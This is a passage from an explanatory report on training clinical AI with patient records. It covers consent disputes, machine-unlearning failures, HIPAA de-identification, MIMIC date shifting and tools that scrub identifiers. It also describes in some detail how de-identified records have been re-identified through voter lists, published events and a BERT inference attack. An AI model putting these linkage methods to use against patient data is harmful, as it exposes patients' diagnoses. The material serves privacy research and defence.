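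If mistrust also made patients less open with their doctors, both their care and the training data would suffer. The opt-out figures are weak evidence that this is happening, because about 95% of patients have not opted out, and those who have may still speak freely to their own doctor.

### The argument for not asking each time

Every patient benefits from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, base a duty to contribute health data on the principle of easy rescue, which holds that people ought to prevent serious harm to others when doing so burdens them very little. Letting researchers use a well-protected record places almost no burden on a patient, and the knowledge gained could save lives. Asking for consent each time adds the cost of forms and, as the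 Dutch figures show, excludes some groups from the data more than others. The resulting model may then work less well for those groups.

The first objection is that a duty to give does not entitle others to take. Most people think they should give to charity, but a charity may not take money from their bank accounts without permission. A defender could answer that the state takes money through taxes, but legislatures set taxes openly, and a hospital's private contract with a company has no such authority. The principle also requires a real prospect of rescue, so it applies less strongly when nobody has shown a model's benefits, or when its owner will charge more than many hospitals can afford.

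Skewed data is a strong objection to opt-in but a much weaker one to opt-out. Tazare and colleagues calculated that if 5% of people opted out at random, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer would still have a 78% chance. They worry more about refusals that are not random, because researchers have no records of the missing patients and so can't measure the distortion.

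For a large archive of old notes, the evidence favours an opt-out system that patients hear about, because it keeps nearly all the data and lets the minority who object opt out. The case for asking patients directly is stronger with new data, because the patient is present and staff can explain the project.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free agreed to transfer patient records to DeepMind. The Information Commissioner later found the transfer unlawful. The records were identifiable and included details such as HIV status and past overdoses. DeepMind used them to test Streams, its phone app for kidney alerts. Most of the patients had no chance to learn of the transfer until *New Scientist* published the agreement in 2016.

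The hospital argued that the app was part of patients' direct care, so implied consent was enough. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, disagreed, because the hospital had sent the records to DeepMind to test the app before any doctor used it for treatment. The Information Commissioner also criticised the number of records used, and required the hospital to change its practices and commission an audit, but did not fine it.

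Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests, and DeepMind said it had not used the records for AI research, so the dispute was about testing software rather than training a model. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. Because the claim covered everyone, it had to rest on the least harm that any member of the group had suffered, which the judges considered too slight for damages.

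### Google's agreements with Ascension and the University of Chicago

In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain operating in 21 states, was moving the records of millions of patients to Google under a program called Project Nightingale. The records included names and dates of birth, and Ascension had not told the patients or their doctors. Google was to store the data and develop tools for searching records and suggesting treatment. The companies said that Google was Ascension's contractor under HIPAA and could use the records only to serve Ascension. The federal health department opened an inquiry, but no penalty became public.

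The Chicago agreement gave Google records without names, but for research on its own models. Google's researchers combined them with records from a California hospital and, in 2018, published models that predicted deaths, readmissions and long stays from the data of 216,221 patients. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in Chicago in 2015, sued in 2019. He argued that the hospital had broken the promise in its privacy notice to get written permission before selling records. He also feared that Google could identify him by matching the dates of his visits with location data from his phone. The appeals court considered this risk speculative, partly because the contract forbade re-identification. The courts never decided whether the hospital should have asked him.

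### Foresight

Foresight is a foundation model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The data contained over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, told King's College London that national data include the minority groups and rare diseases that research often leaves out.

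GPs had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported that the pilot was restricted to such research, but the launch announcement in May 2025 also mentioned predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs objected that they had not known GP data were being used to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England paused the project for an internal review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*. The college's chair warned in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients must be able to trust that their data will not be used beyond what they have permitted. In July the campaign group medConfidential (2025)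 complained to the Commissioner that NHS England could not show it had properly approved the use of the data.

Foresight was still paused in autumn 2026. That August the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length. They had trained several versions of the model, one on the full dataset, and begun evaluating the predictions. When the pause began, they had not yet asked to release any results from the secure environment, so nobody outside it can check how well the model works.

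The Commissioner's findings do not appear to be public, and in September 2025 the office withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The fullest account comes from medConfidential, a fierce critic of the project. It says the Commissioner accepted that Foresight was Covid research and held NHS England responsible for the data, rather than Health Data Research UK, the institute that arranged the researchers' access. It also says that other projects using the same data later went to NHS England's independent advisers, but Foresight never did. A 2026 government direction now allows some wider use of the pandemic GP data, but it seems to concern people who have agreed to join research studies, so it would not clearly cover Foresight.

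The doctors complained that NHS England had collected Foresight's data for one purpose and seemed to be using them for another. No one has reported a leak from the model. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential proposes that researchers test such models inside the secure environment and take out only the medical findings, because a large model may contain patient data.

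### Commercial sale and benefit sharing

People who would gladly help researchers may not want to help a company make money. When Ipsos MORI surveyed the British public for *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), 17% opposed commercial access to health data under any circumstances, although about half supported it for research. Studies of consent often leave out this distinction. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* reports strong support among German rheumatology patients, but does not examine whether company involvement affected their decisions. A signed consent form that mentions only "research" is therefore poor evidence that a patient accepts the sale of their data.

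Paying patients individually would achieve little. If a company paid $1 million for the 100,000 notes, each of the 44,000 patients would get about $23 before deducting the cost of finding them. Benefits usually go to the hospital instead, as cash, free software or, as in Chicago, a licence to the finished model. A licence is valuable only if the hospital can use the model, and patients treated elsewhere gain nothing from it.

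Sensyne Health, a British firm, gave several NHS trusts shares in return for access to de-identified patient records, but it nearly ran out of money in 2022 and left the stock market. Shares also give a hospital a financial reason to approve the company's next request for records. A fixed discount on the product for all public hospitals would be easier to value and would reach more of the patients whose records helped build it.

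### Withdrawal after training

When a patient withdraws consent after training, the influence of their records is hard to remove from the model. Each batch of records slightly changes nearly all of the model's parameters, and later batches build on those changes, so no particular set of parameters holds one patient's contribution.

If a patient withdraws consent after a model has been trained, the certain remedy is to remove her records and retrain the model from the start. This takes little computation for a small predictor but a great deal for a large language model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Only the model trained on the shard containing the withdrawn record then needs retraining. This was 4.6 times as fast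 as full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.4 times as fast on a harder image task.

The saving also shrinks as withdrawals accumulate. With 44,000 patients in 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining a twentieth of the system. If 1% of patients withdrew, those 440 people would almost certainly be spread over all 20 shards, so the developer would have to retrain everything.

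Other methods of machine unlearning adjust the finished model instead. A common one trains it to do worse on the withdrawn records while keeping its performance on the rest. In 2024 several teams found that this often hides information without removing it:

- Shi, Lee and colleagues, in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on language models that had learned from news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious leakage about which texts had been in the training data. The methods also damaged the models' general performance and coped poorly with repeated requests.
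- Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, stored the treated models at lower numerical precision, a routine way to save memory. For methods designed to preserve performance, the share of "forgotten" knowledge that the models retained rose from 21% to 83%.
- Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained treated models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

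Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied unlearning to a model, then used its outputs to train a partly randomised copy of it. At the method's strongest setting, the removed material was as hard to recover as after full retraining without the unwanted data, and the method used 60–80% as much computation. They tested it on small language and arithmetic tasks. None of these four studies used hospital records.

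For now, a hospital should promise patients only what it can deliver. It can say that a withdrawal applies from the next training run, keep a list of the patients whose data trained each version of the model, and set a date for retiring old versions. If the developer retrains every year anyway, leaving out patients who have withdrawn adds almost nothing to the cost.

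## Removing identifiers and testing whether records can be traced back

A hospital that wants to release discharge notes as de-identified data can follow either of HIPAA's two standards. Safe Harbor requires removing 18 types of identifier, while Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgement of the risk that patients could be re-identified.

### Safe Harbor

The list, which eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives in full, applies to patients' relatives, employers and household members as well as to the patients themselves. Three of the items take most of the work:

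1. Names. The names of doctors and other staff may stay.
2. Places smaller than a state, including towns and counties. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the American postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise it must write 000.
3. Dates connected with the patient, except for the year. Ages up to 89 may stay, but everyone older goes into a single category of "90 or older".

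The other fifteen are telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, health plan numbers, account numbers, certificate and licence numbers, vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The federal health department's 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* does not allow de-identified records to contain even parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. A hospital may give each patient a new code so that it can find the original record again, but it must not derive the code from the patient's details or share the key.

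The rule on actual knowledge may require the hospital to remove more than these 18 items. For example, the hospital has to remove a note's description of the patient as a former president of the state university, or its mention of an unusually large multiple birth that newspapers covered. However, HHS does not treat a hospital's awareness of published research on re-identification as actual knowledge about its own data, so a new study of such attacks does not by itself make an existing release unlawful.

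The rule for tables also covers free text, where it is harder to apply. A stand-alone "Newark, NJ" in an intake note might be the patient's home, the site of a car accident or the location of a previous doctor. HHS lets the hospital leave it in because nobody can tell which of these it refers to.

### Expert Determination

An expert doesn't need a particular degree, but the regulator can examine the expert's experience and must be able to see the written analysis.

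1. The expert establishes who will receive the data and what other information that recipient could reasonably obtain.
2. For each detail, the expert asks how stable it is, how many people share it, and whether it also appears in a source that gives names. A birth date never changes and is in many public registers. A blood glucose result changes daily and is in almost none.
3. If the risk is too high, the expert removes values, makes them coarser (a five-year age band in place of an age) or alters them slightly at random.
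4. The expert measures the risk again, repeats the third step if necessary, and documents the method and the result.

To trace a record back to a person, an attacker needs a combination of details that few people share, a second source that links those details to names, and a way to match the two. How many people share the details depends heavily on how precise they are. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%. Access to the second source can depend on its price. When HHS wrote its guidance, the voter list was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin.

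The regulation doesn't define a "very small" risk numerically, and HHS declines to set a number because the same table may be safe with one recipient and risky with another. Some experts put an end date on their certificates because computing power and public data both grow. This standard appeals to developers because an expert may let useful details stay, such as exact dates, if the recipient accepts strict conditions. However, two competent experts may disagree about the same data.

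### k-anonymity on six patients

Age and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers, details that identify a person only in combination with others. K-anonymity is a common measure of how much they expose people. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. Here are six invented patients, before and after an expert has generalised their ages and ZIP codes.

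| Patient | Age before | ZIP before | Age after | ZIP after | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 02115 | 30–39 | 021xx | Asthma |
| 2 | 34 | 02118 | 30–39 | 021xx | HIV infection |
| 3 | 38 | 02116 | 30–39 | 021xx | Appendicitis |
| 4 | 62 | 02445 | 60–69 | 024xx | Lung cancer |
| 5 | 65 | 02446 | 60–69 | 024xx | Lung cancer |
| 6 | 69 | 02467 | 60–69 | 024xx | Lung cancer |

Before the change, every row is unique, so k = 1. A neighbour who knows that patient 2 is 34, lives in 02118 and was in this hospital can find the patient's row and see the HIV infection. After the change, k = 3, so the neighbour finds three matching rows and has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one.

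The neighbour of patient 5 learns much more, because all three people in their sixties have lung cancer. This reveals the diagnosis even though the neighbour can't tell which row is patient 5's. k-anonymity limits how well someone can pick out a record, but it doesn't protect a sensitive value that everyone in a group shares. An expert has to check the sensitive columns separately.

Safe Harbor does not guarantee k-anonymity either. It would allow exact ages with three-digit ZIP codes, which would leave all six rows unique within the table. These patients are protected because many other people of the same age live in the same large area, so a stranger cannot be sure that a matching row belongs to the person they have in mind. Someone who already knows that the person was a patient has fewer people to rule out.

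HHS sets no required value of k. A higher value protects people better but removes detail, since a model trained on the right-hand columns cannot distinguish a 60-year-old patient from a 69-year-old. This affects unusual patients most, because a lone 88-year-old from a distant town would match nobody and would have to be removed from the table. k-anonymity can also cover only a few columns. An intensive-care stay contains hundreds of measurements, and practically every patient is unique when all of them are combined. The expert therefore has to decide which columns an outsider could plausibly know.

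### Date shifting in MIMIC

The MIMIC team followed the Safe Harbor list. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how they replaced patient and admission numbers with random ones and, where they could, drew up lists of permitted values and filtered the data against them. They also left out people listed as needing extra protection. Dates were harder to de-identify because a model needs the order of events.

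They solved this by moving all of a patient's dates into the future by the same random number of days. Suppose the woman with pneumonia arrived on Wednesday 14 January 2015 at 22:10, and her first lactate result came at 22:55. If her shift is 49,874 days, the database shows her arriving on Tuesday 3 August 2151 at 22:10, with the lactate still 45 minutes later. The next patient gets a different shift. All the shifted dates fall between 2100 and 2200.

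For one shifted year per patient, the team also publishes a three-year period that contains the real year, so that researchers can study how practice changes over time. This woman's 2151 would be listed as a year from 2014 to 2016. If she came back in 2152, the real year of that visit was between 2015 and 2017.

Shifting each patient's dates by a different amount removes information that analysts need. A winter pneumonia may now appear in August, so a model cannot learn that influenza is seasonal, and researchers cannot match the stay to that week's weather or air pollution. Two patients who appear in the unit on the same day were probably there years apart, which rules out studies of crowding or of infections that spread between beds. The real year is given only as a range, and the range 2020 to 2022 groups patients from before the Covid vaccines with patients from after them. Developers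 can therefore only roughly separate early years for training from later years for testing.

According to MIT, the date shifts in the older MIMIC-III did the opposite, keeping the weekday and season but removing the year. MIMIC-III is therefore still better for studying whether patients admitted at weekends do worse, while MIMIC-IV is better for studying whether care has changed over time.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both alter the ages of patients over 89, so high ages need care in analysis. MIMIC-IV records all these patients as 91. MIMIC-III gives them an age of about 300, which an inattentive analyst may feed straight into a model. If 95 patients are 65 and five appear as 300, their average age comes out as 77. The team also deletes deaths that happened more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so MIT warns researchers to design survival studies accordingly.

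Shifting dates leaves the gaps between them intact. Someone who knows that a colleague went into hospital three times, first 12 and then 40 days apart, could search the records for that pattern. Few people know such details about someone else, but relatives, employers and insurers sometimes do.

### Finding identifiers in notes

The oldest tools for finding identifiers in notes are rule-based. They use patterns that match the format of a date or telephone number, and dictionaries of surnames and towns. They are fast and predictable but handle ambiguous words like "Brown" or "May" poorly. Machine-learning tools are trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and they use the surrounding words to distinguish a doctor named Brown from brown sputum. The newest approach is to give a general language model instructions and a few examples for listing or replacing every identifier.

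Researchers judge these tools mainly by recall, the share of identifiers that the tool finds. Precision is the share of removed text that was identifying. Two studies compared the three approaches. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) used intensive-care nursing notes, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas.

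| Method | Recall, nursing notes (Burkin) | Recall, children's cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Trained name-finder | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| Stanford's TiDE (rules and name-finder) | Not in the comparison | 75.9% |
| Language model | 95.6% (Gemma 4) | 96.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 98.3% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| Name-finder and language model together | 98.7% | Not in the comparison |

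Pattern matching probably did better in Texas because 72% of the identifiers there were dates, which follow regular formats. TiDE normally uses a list of each patient's known details, but Palacios and colleagues ran it without one to make the comparison with the language models fair. The 75.9% figure therefore understates its performance in practice.

The gains in recall came with more deletions of ordinary text. On the nursing notes, the language model alone had a precision of 87.6%. When Burkin added the name-finder, recall rose by three points but precision fell to 57.1%, so over two-fifths of what the two removed together was harmless. In Texas, DeepSeek made 2,264 unnecessary deletions and Sonnet made 679. Asking a model to check its own work can also lower recall. When Burkin had the language model review the identifiers it had found, it rejected a quarter of the real ones.

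A model trained to find names in one hospital's notes may do badly on another's. Burkin cites one that found 39% of the names in these nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Language models adapt more easily, but they can miss identifiers specific to one hospital. In Texas, Sonnet often left in "TCH", the abbreviation for Texas Children's Hospital, and the names of hospital buildings. After Palacios and colleagues described such identifiers in the instructions, it caught 48 of the 61 it had missed.

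Recall figures also depend on the human annotators, because a published recall of 98% means that the system removed 98% of the identifiers they marked. In the Texas notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers.

Results also vary with the type of note. Burkin's final system missed 10 of 889 identifiers in a separate set of nursing notes, a recall of 98.9%, but its recall on discharge summaries was 95.3%. Burkin had built those summaries by filling the blanks in MIMIC's notes with invented details. The system found 99.96% of the details inserted where the context showed what kind of detail belonged in the blank. Where the context did not show this, Burkin inserted a name, and the system found only 89.2% of these names. Some of them may read oddly in context, so identifiers in real summaries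 could be easier to find. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* also cites a test by Wiest and colleagues, published in 2025, in which a language model running on local computers removed about 99.2% of the identifying text from 250 clinical letters. Running the model locally matters to hospitals that are not allowed to send notes to an outside service.

### What 99% recall means for a whole archive

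A recall of 99% sounds safe, but each note gives the software many chances to fail. If a note contains 20 identifiers and the misses are independent, the chance that the software catches all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

If de-identification software has a recall of 99%, meaning it finds 99% of identifiers, about 18% of notes with 20 identifiers would keep at least one. In an archive of 100,000 such notes, that is about 18,000. Burkin's discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each, so about 45% of them would keep at least one at the same recall. Reducing the share to 1% for notes with 20 identifiers would require a recall of about 99.95%.

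The independence assumption probably overstates the number of affected notes, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname tends to miss it every time it occurs in a note. Missing 1% of the archive's 2 million identifiers would leave 20,000 misses. If these came in clusters of four, they would affect about 5,000 notes. But those notes would expose their patients more, and people with surnames that are rare in the training data would bear more of the risk.

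Missing a full name is much worse than missing the date of a blood test, because the name identifies the patient and the date helps an attacker very little. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor to report recall for names separately, along with the share of notes that still contain any name.

### Replacing identifiers with realistic surrogates

The MIMIC team ran two programs over its notes and put three underscores in place of anything that either program flagged. If both programs miss a name, it stands out among the blanks, as in "___ came in with her daughter, Teresa Okafor, on ___."

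The alternative is to replace each real detail with an invented one, so that the sentence might read "Mrs Lindqvist came in with her daughter, Teresa Okafor, on 9 June." If the software misses a real name, a reader cannot tell it from the invented ones. At 99% recall, only one in a hundred identifiers in the released notes is real. Researchers call this method hiding in plain sight. TiDE uses it, and *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release* describes how TiDE builds its replacements from public sources such as census lists.

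Surrogates also suit the training of language models because they keep the sentences normal. A model trained on notes full of underscores will tend to write underscores. The software has to use the same surrogate for a patient throughout the record. If a patient is Mrs Lindqvist in one note and Mrs Payne in the next, the model may learn that a patient's name can change between notes. The software must also shift dates in the notes by the same number of days as dates in the tables. Otherwise, an operation could appear to have taken place before the patient arrived.

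The method is weakest against someone who knows the patient. Teresa Okafor's colleague would recognise her name among any number of invented ones.

### Tracing people by linkage

The best-known re-identification used hospital records of state employees, which a Massachusetts agency released in the 1990s without names but with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find the records of the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney later estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans, more than the "over 50%" in the federal guidance. Her work influenced the Safe Harbor list, which allows only the year of birth and part of the ZIP code to be kept.

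Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, re-examined the Weld case in 2012. The voter list had about 54,000 names, but the city had nearly 100,000 people. Another man with the same birth date and ZIP code might not have registered to vote, so the list could not prove that the record was Weld's. Sweeney could be confident because Weld was famous and newspapers had covered his collapse at a public event. Barth-Jones concluded that the case was weak evidence about the risk to ordinary patients, particularly once HIPAA was in force.

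This is a fair objection to the Weld case, but newspapers also report ordinary people's accidents and illnesses. Sweeney later compared such reports with hospital discharge data from Washington State, which had no names or addresses. She matched 35 of 81 named patients (43%) to a single record, as Palacios and colleagues recount. That rate applies to people whose hospital stays had been reported in the news, and the data were more detailed than Safe Harbor would allow.

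In August 2016 Australia's health department published billing records for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, covering some thirty years. It had encrypted the identity numbers and moved the dates by up to two weeks. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne worked out how to reverse the encryption of the doctors' numbers. The department withdrew the data but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. In December 2017 the researchers reported that they had used a few publicly known facts, such as the dates of operations or the births of children, to find unique records that fitted seven prominent Australians, including members of parliament. As Barth-Jones's argument implies, a unique match in a one-in-ten sample may still be the wrong person. But long histories are hard to disguise, because each extra event rules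 out more of the other candidates.

### Predicting the missing details with a language model

These attacks used details that the publisher had left in the data. In *Paradox of De-identification* (February 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could infer details that the hospital had removed. They collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, and scrubbed them with Philter, a widely used rule-based tool. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from a scrubbed note: the patient's sex, neighbourhood (one of the five boroughs or elsewhere) and type of insurance, whether the patient's home area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.

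The model beat guessing on all six, even when it had learned from only 1,000 notes. It got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the neighbourhood, they compared three kinds of input:

| Input | AUROC for neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Diagnosis alone | 0.586 |
| Scrubbed note | 0.784 |
| Original note with identifiers | 0.828 |

Scrubbing removed only 0.044 of the original note's 0.328 advantage over guessing. The rest comes from medical facts, which differ between neighbourhoods, and from remarks about a patient's life. Jiang and colleagues do not report Philter's recall on their notes, so some of the advantage may also come from place names that it missed. In Burkin's comparison, Philter found more than 95% of the identifiers in discharge summaries, which would still leave several in a typical summary. Missed place names do not affect the result for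 diagnosis alone, which is much weaker.

The second stage was an attack on about 17,000 patients whose notes the model had not seen. The attacker predicts the six facts, finds everyone on a patient list who fits them, and picks one person at random. The chance of success is the chance that the right patient is in the group, divided by the size of the group. At the best setting, the success rate was 0.34%. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact reached at most 0.0091%, so the model's rate was about 37 times as high.

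Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the complete patient list, including facts that few outsiders know. A voter list gives names and addresses, but not dates of hospital visits or insurance details. Someone who stole the hospital's patient index would have the dates and insurance details, but would already know who the patients were, though perhaps not their diagnoses.

The rate also depends on the length of the list. If the right patient is in the predicted group 34% of the time and the group contains 100 people, the rate is 0.34 / 100 = 0.34%. If the list becomes ten times as long and the new people resemble the old ones, the group grows to 1,000 and the rate falls to 0.034%.

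| People on the list | People in the group | Success rate | Correct picks if the attacker tries everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 100 | 0.34% | About 58 |
| 170,000 | 1,000 | 0.034% | About 58 |
| 278 million | 1.6 million | 0.00002% | About 58 |

Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed (the product is about 945,000). This estimate is invalid because the rate would not stay at 0.34% on a list that long. Their estimate of 170 patients in MIMIC-IV has the same problem on a smaller scale. An attacker who knew which hospital each note came from and held a separate list for every hospital could add up the successes, but that attack is much more demanding.

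The study understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes an attacker would pick at random from the group. If a note mentions a rare disease, a job and a hobby, someone with a search engine might be able to narrow 100 candidates to one, and current language models are far more capable than BERT. Jiang and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment is good evidence that scrubbed notes still contain information about who the patient is, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people anyone could identify.

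### Why there are so few known cases

Although records can be traced back to patients, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, found few reports in the medical literature of anyone publicly identifying people in open health data. They also searched more than 10,000 American news outlets for stories about re-identification from September 2016 to September 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 143 discussed the subject in theory, 20 covered research and 23 described a real case, none of which involved health data.

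They argue that the risk is too small to justify restricting access, which would most harm patients in poorer countries, whose data are already scarce. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) reports that in the same five years, thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people from systems that were supposed to be secure. A criminal who can steal records with names and Social Security numbers has little reason to try to identify people from records without them. The study's senior author, Leo Celi, helped to create MIMIC, so he has a stake in open data, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

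The search missed the Australian case, which falls within those five years, because Seastedt and colleagues looked only at American outlets and removed coverage of events abroad. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes an older Canadian case, in which a national broadcaster obtained the government's database of drug reactions, matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, and contacted her family for a programme about the drug.

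The Canadian and Australian cases became public because the people responsible were journalists and academics, who publish their findings. An insurer or data broker that matched records to names would keep quiet, and the patients would have no way to notice. The official statistics would not show it either. American hospitals must report large breaches of protected records, but de-identified data are no longer protected, so a company that re-identifies them may not have to report it.

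There is even less evidence about free text. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, a British study from 2020, points out that nobody knows how likely re-identification from notes is, because so few notes have been shared. The news search also ended before language models could read thousands of notes and search the web for matches.

The absence of cases is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not been blackmailing patients using open research databases, since some victims would have gone to the police or the press. It is weak evidence that companies have not been quietly matching records to people. It is also consistent with the results from New York. An attacker with a success rate of 0.34% is right about three times in 1,000 and cannot tell which guesses are right, so the attack would be of little use until something else confirmed the match.

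### Testing a release before it leaves the hospital

A hospital can test its own data without settling this argument. It can first have people read a random sample of the scrubbed notes. If they read 300 and find no leftover names, up to 1% of all the notes could still contain one, or 1,000 notes in an archive of 100,000. (This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of notes read.) Reading 3,000 notes and finding no names lowers the limit to 100 notes, but takes 150 hours at three minutes a note. The readers will also miss some identifiers, as the annotators in Texas did, so it helps to run a language model over the same sample and have someone review what it flags.

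The second check is to try to identify patients from the data. The hospital has the complete patient list, which an outsider would lack, so it can repeat the New York experiment in the worst case for privacy and report the number of correct matches along with the length of the list. It can also ask a few people who have never seen the originals to identify patients in a sample, using news reports, obituaries and social media. The cases from Washington State and Canada suggest starting with the patients who are easiest to find, such as those who had rare diseases, died young or were in accidents reported in the newspaper. If the testers succeed, the hospital can cut the revealing passages, leave those notes out, or keep the whole archive on its own computers and let researchers work on it there.

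## Checking records for gaps, copying, timing errors and weak labels

Removing identifiers from hospital records does not correct the errors in them. Values are missing, doctors paste old text into new notes, entries have the wrong time, and a diagnosis code may not mean that the patient had the disease. A model trained on these records can still score well, because the records used to test it usually contain the same faults.

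*Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records* (de Andrade, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent overview of these problems in intensive care. It covers 29 studies chosen from 281 relevant ones. One reviewer made most of the selections, a second checked a random tenth of them, and nobody applied a formal test for bias. Several of the 29 are themselves reviews, so a number in the abstract may have already passed through two or three publications.

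Some of the review's figures are also narrower than they appear. The claim that 34% of medication errors in ICUs are related to the electronic record is based on 1,622 events in two units. The review credits real-time monitoring with 99.2% accuracy at detecting anomalies, but that figure comes from a study on detecting hospital insiders who misuse records. An example of alerts making records more complete comes from HIV care in Rwanda. The review is useful for identifying what can go wrong in hospital data, but it is a poor source for estimating how often these problems occur.

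### Missing values

If a laboratory technician drops a tube of blood, the result is missing completely at random, since it could have been anyone's tube. Statisticians use the similar term "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information, such as the patient's age. A developer can then estimate the missing value from the recorded ones, a method called imputation. Many gaps in hospital data have a different cause, such as a doctor not ordering a lactate test because the patient looked well. This is called informative missingness, where the presence or absence of a value is evidence about the patient or the care.

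In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with survival. In a second comparison, of 174 tests, the timing of the order (the hour, the weekday and the time since the last such test) predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them.

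Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried. Agniel and colleagues analyzed each laboratory test separately in deliberately simple models, so their findings do not mean that a model with access to the whole record would learn more from when tests were done than from their results.

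Gaps in laboratory results can help predict death even in intensive care, where staff test everyone often. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) replaced every result for 36 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III with a missingness indicator, which is 0 if the value is present and 1 if it is absent. A simple model given only the first day's indicators predicted death within 30 days of leaving the unit with an AUROC of about 0.68.

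One of the review's main figures, that over 40% of predictive features were missingness indicators, also comes from this study. Sharafoddini and colleagues gave their selection method 36 test results and 36 missingness indicators, so choosing at random would have produced about 50% indicators. The first-day share of about 45% is therefore unremarkable, but it rose above 60% on the third day, when doctors were ordering tests more selectively. De Andrade and colleagues suggest that gaps may be more informative than recorded values, but in the original study a standard severity score predicted death better than the indicators alone. The review's other figure, that some variables are missing over 80% of the time, also matches this study, in which the rarest test was missing for 88.3% of patients.

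A developer can repeat the experiment in an afternoon by training a model on the indicators alone. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, the gaps are informative and deleting the incomplete records is a mistake. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. A dataset of only complete records would therefore over-represent very sick people.

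The usual remedy for a missing value is to impute it and keep an indicator that it was missing, so that the model can distinguish a measured lactate level from an estimated one. Khaled and colleagues describe a 2024 MIMIC-IV benchmark in which general-purpose neural networks matched the specialised one once they received such indicators.

Analysts can also mistake a pattern in how staff test patients for a biological one. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm came from staff testing the sicker patients more often.

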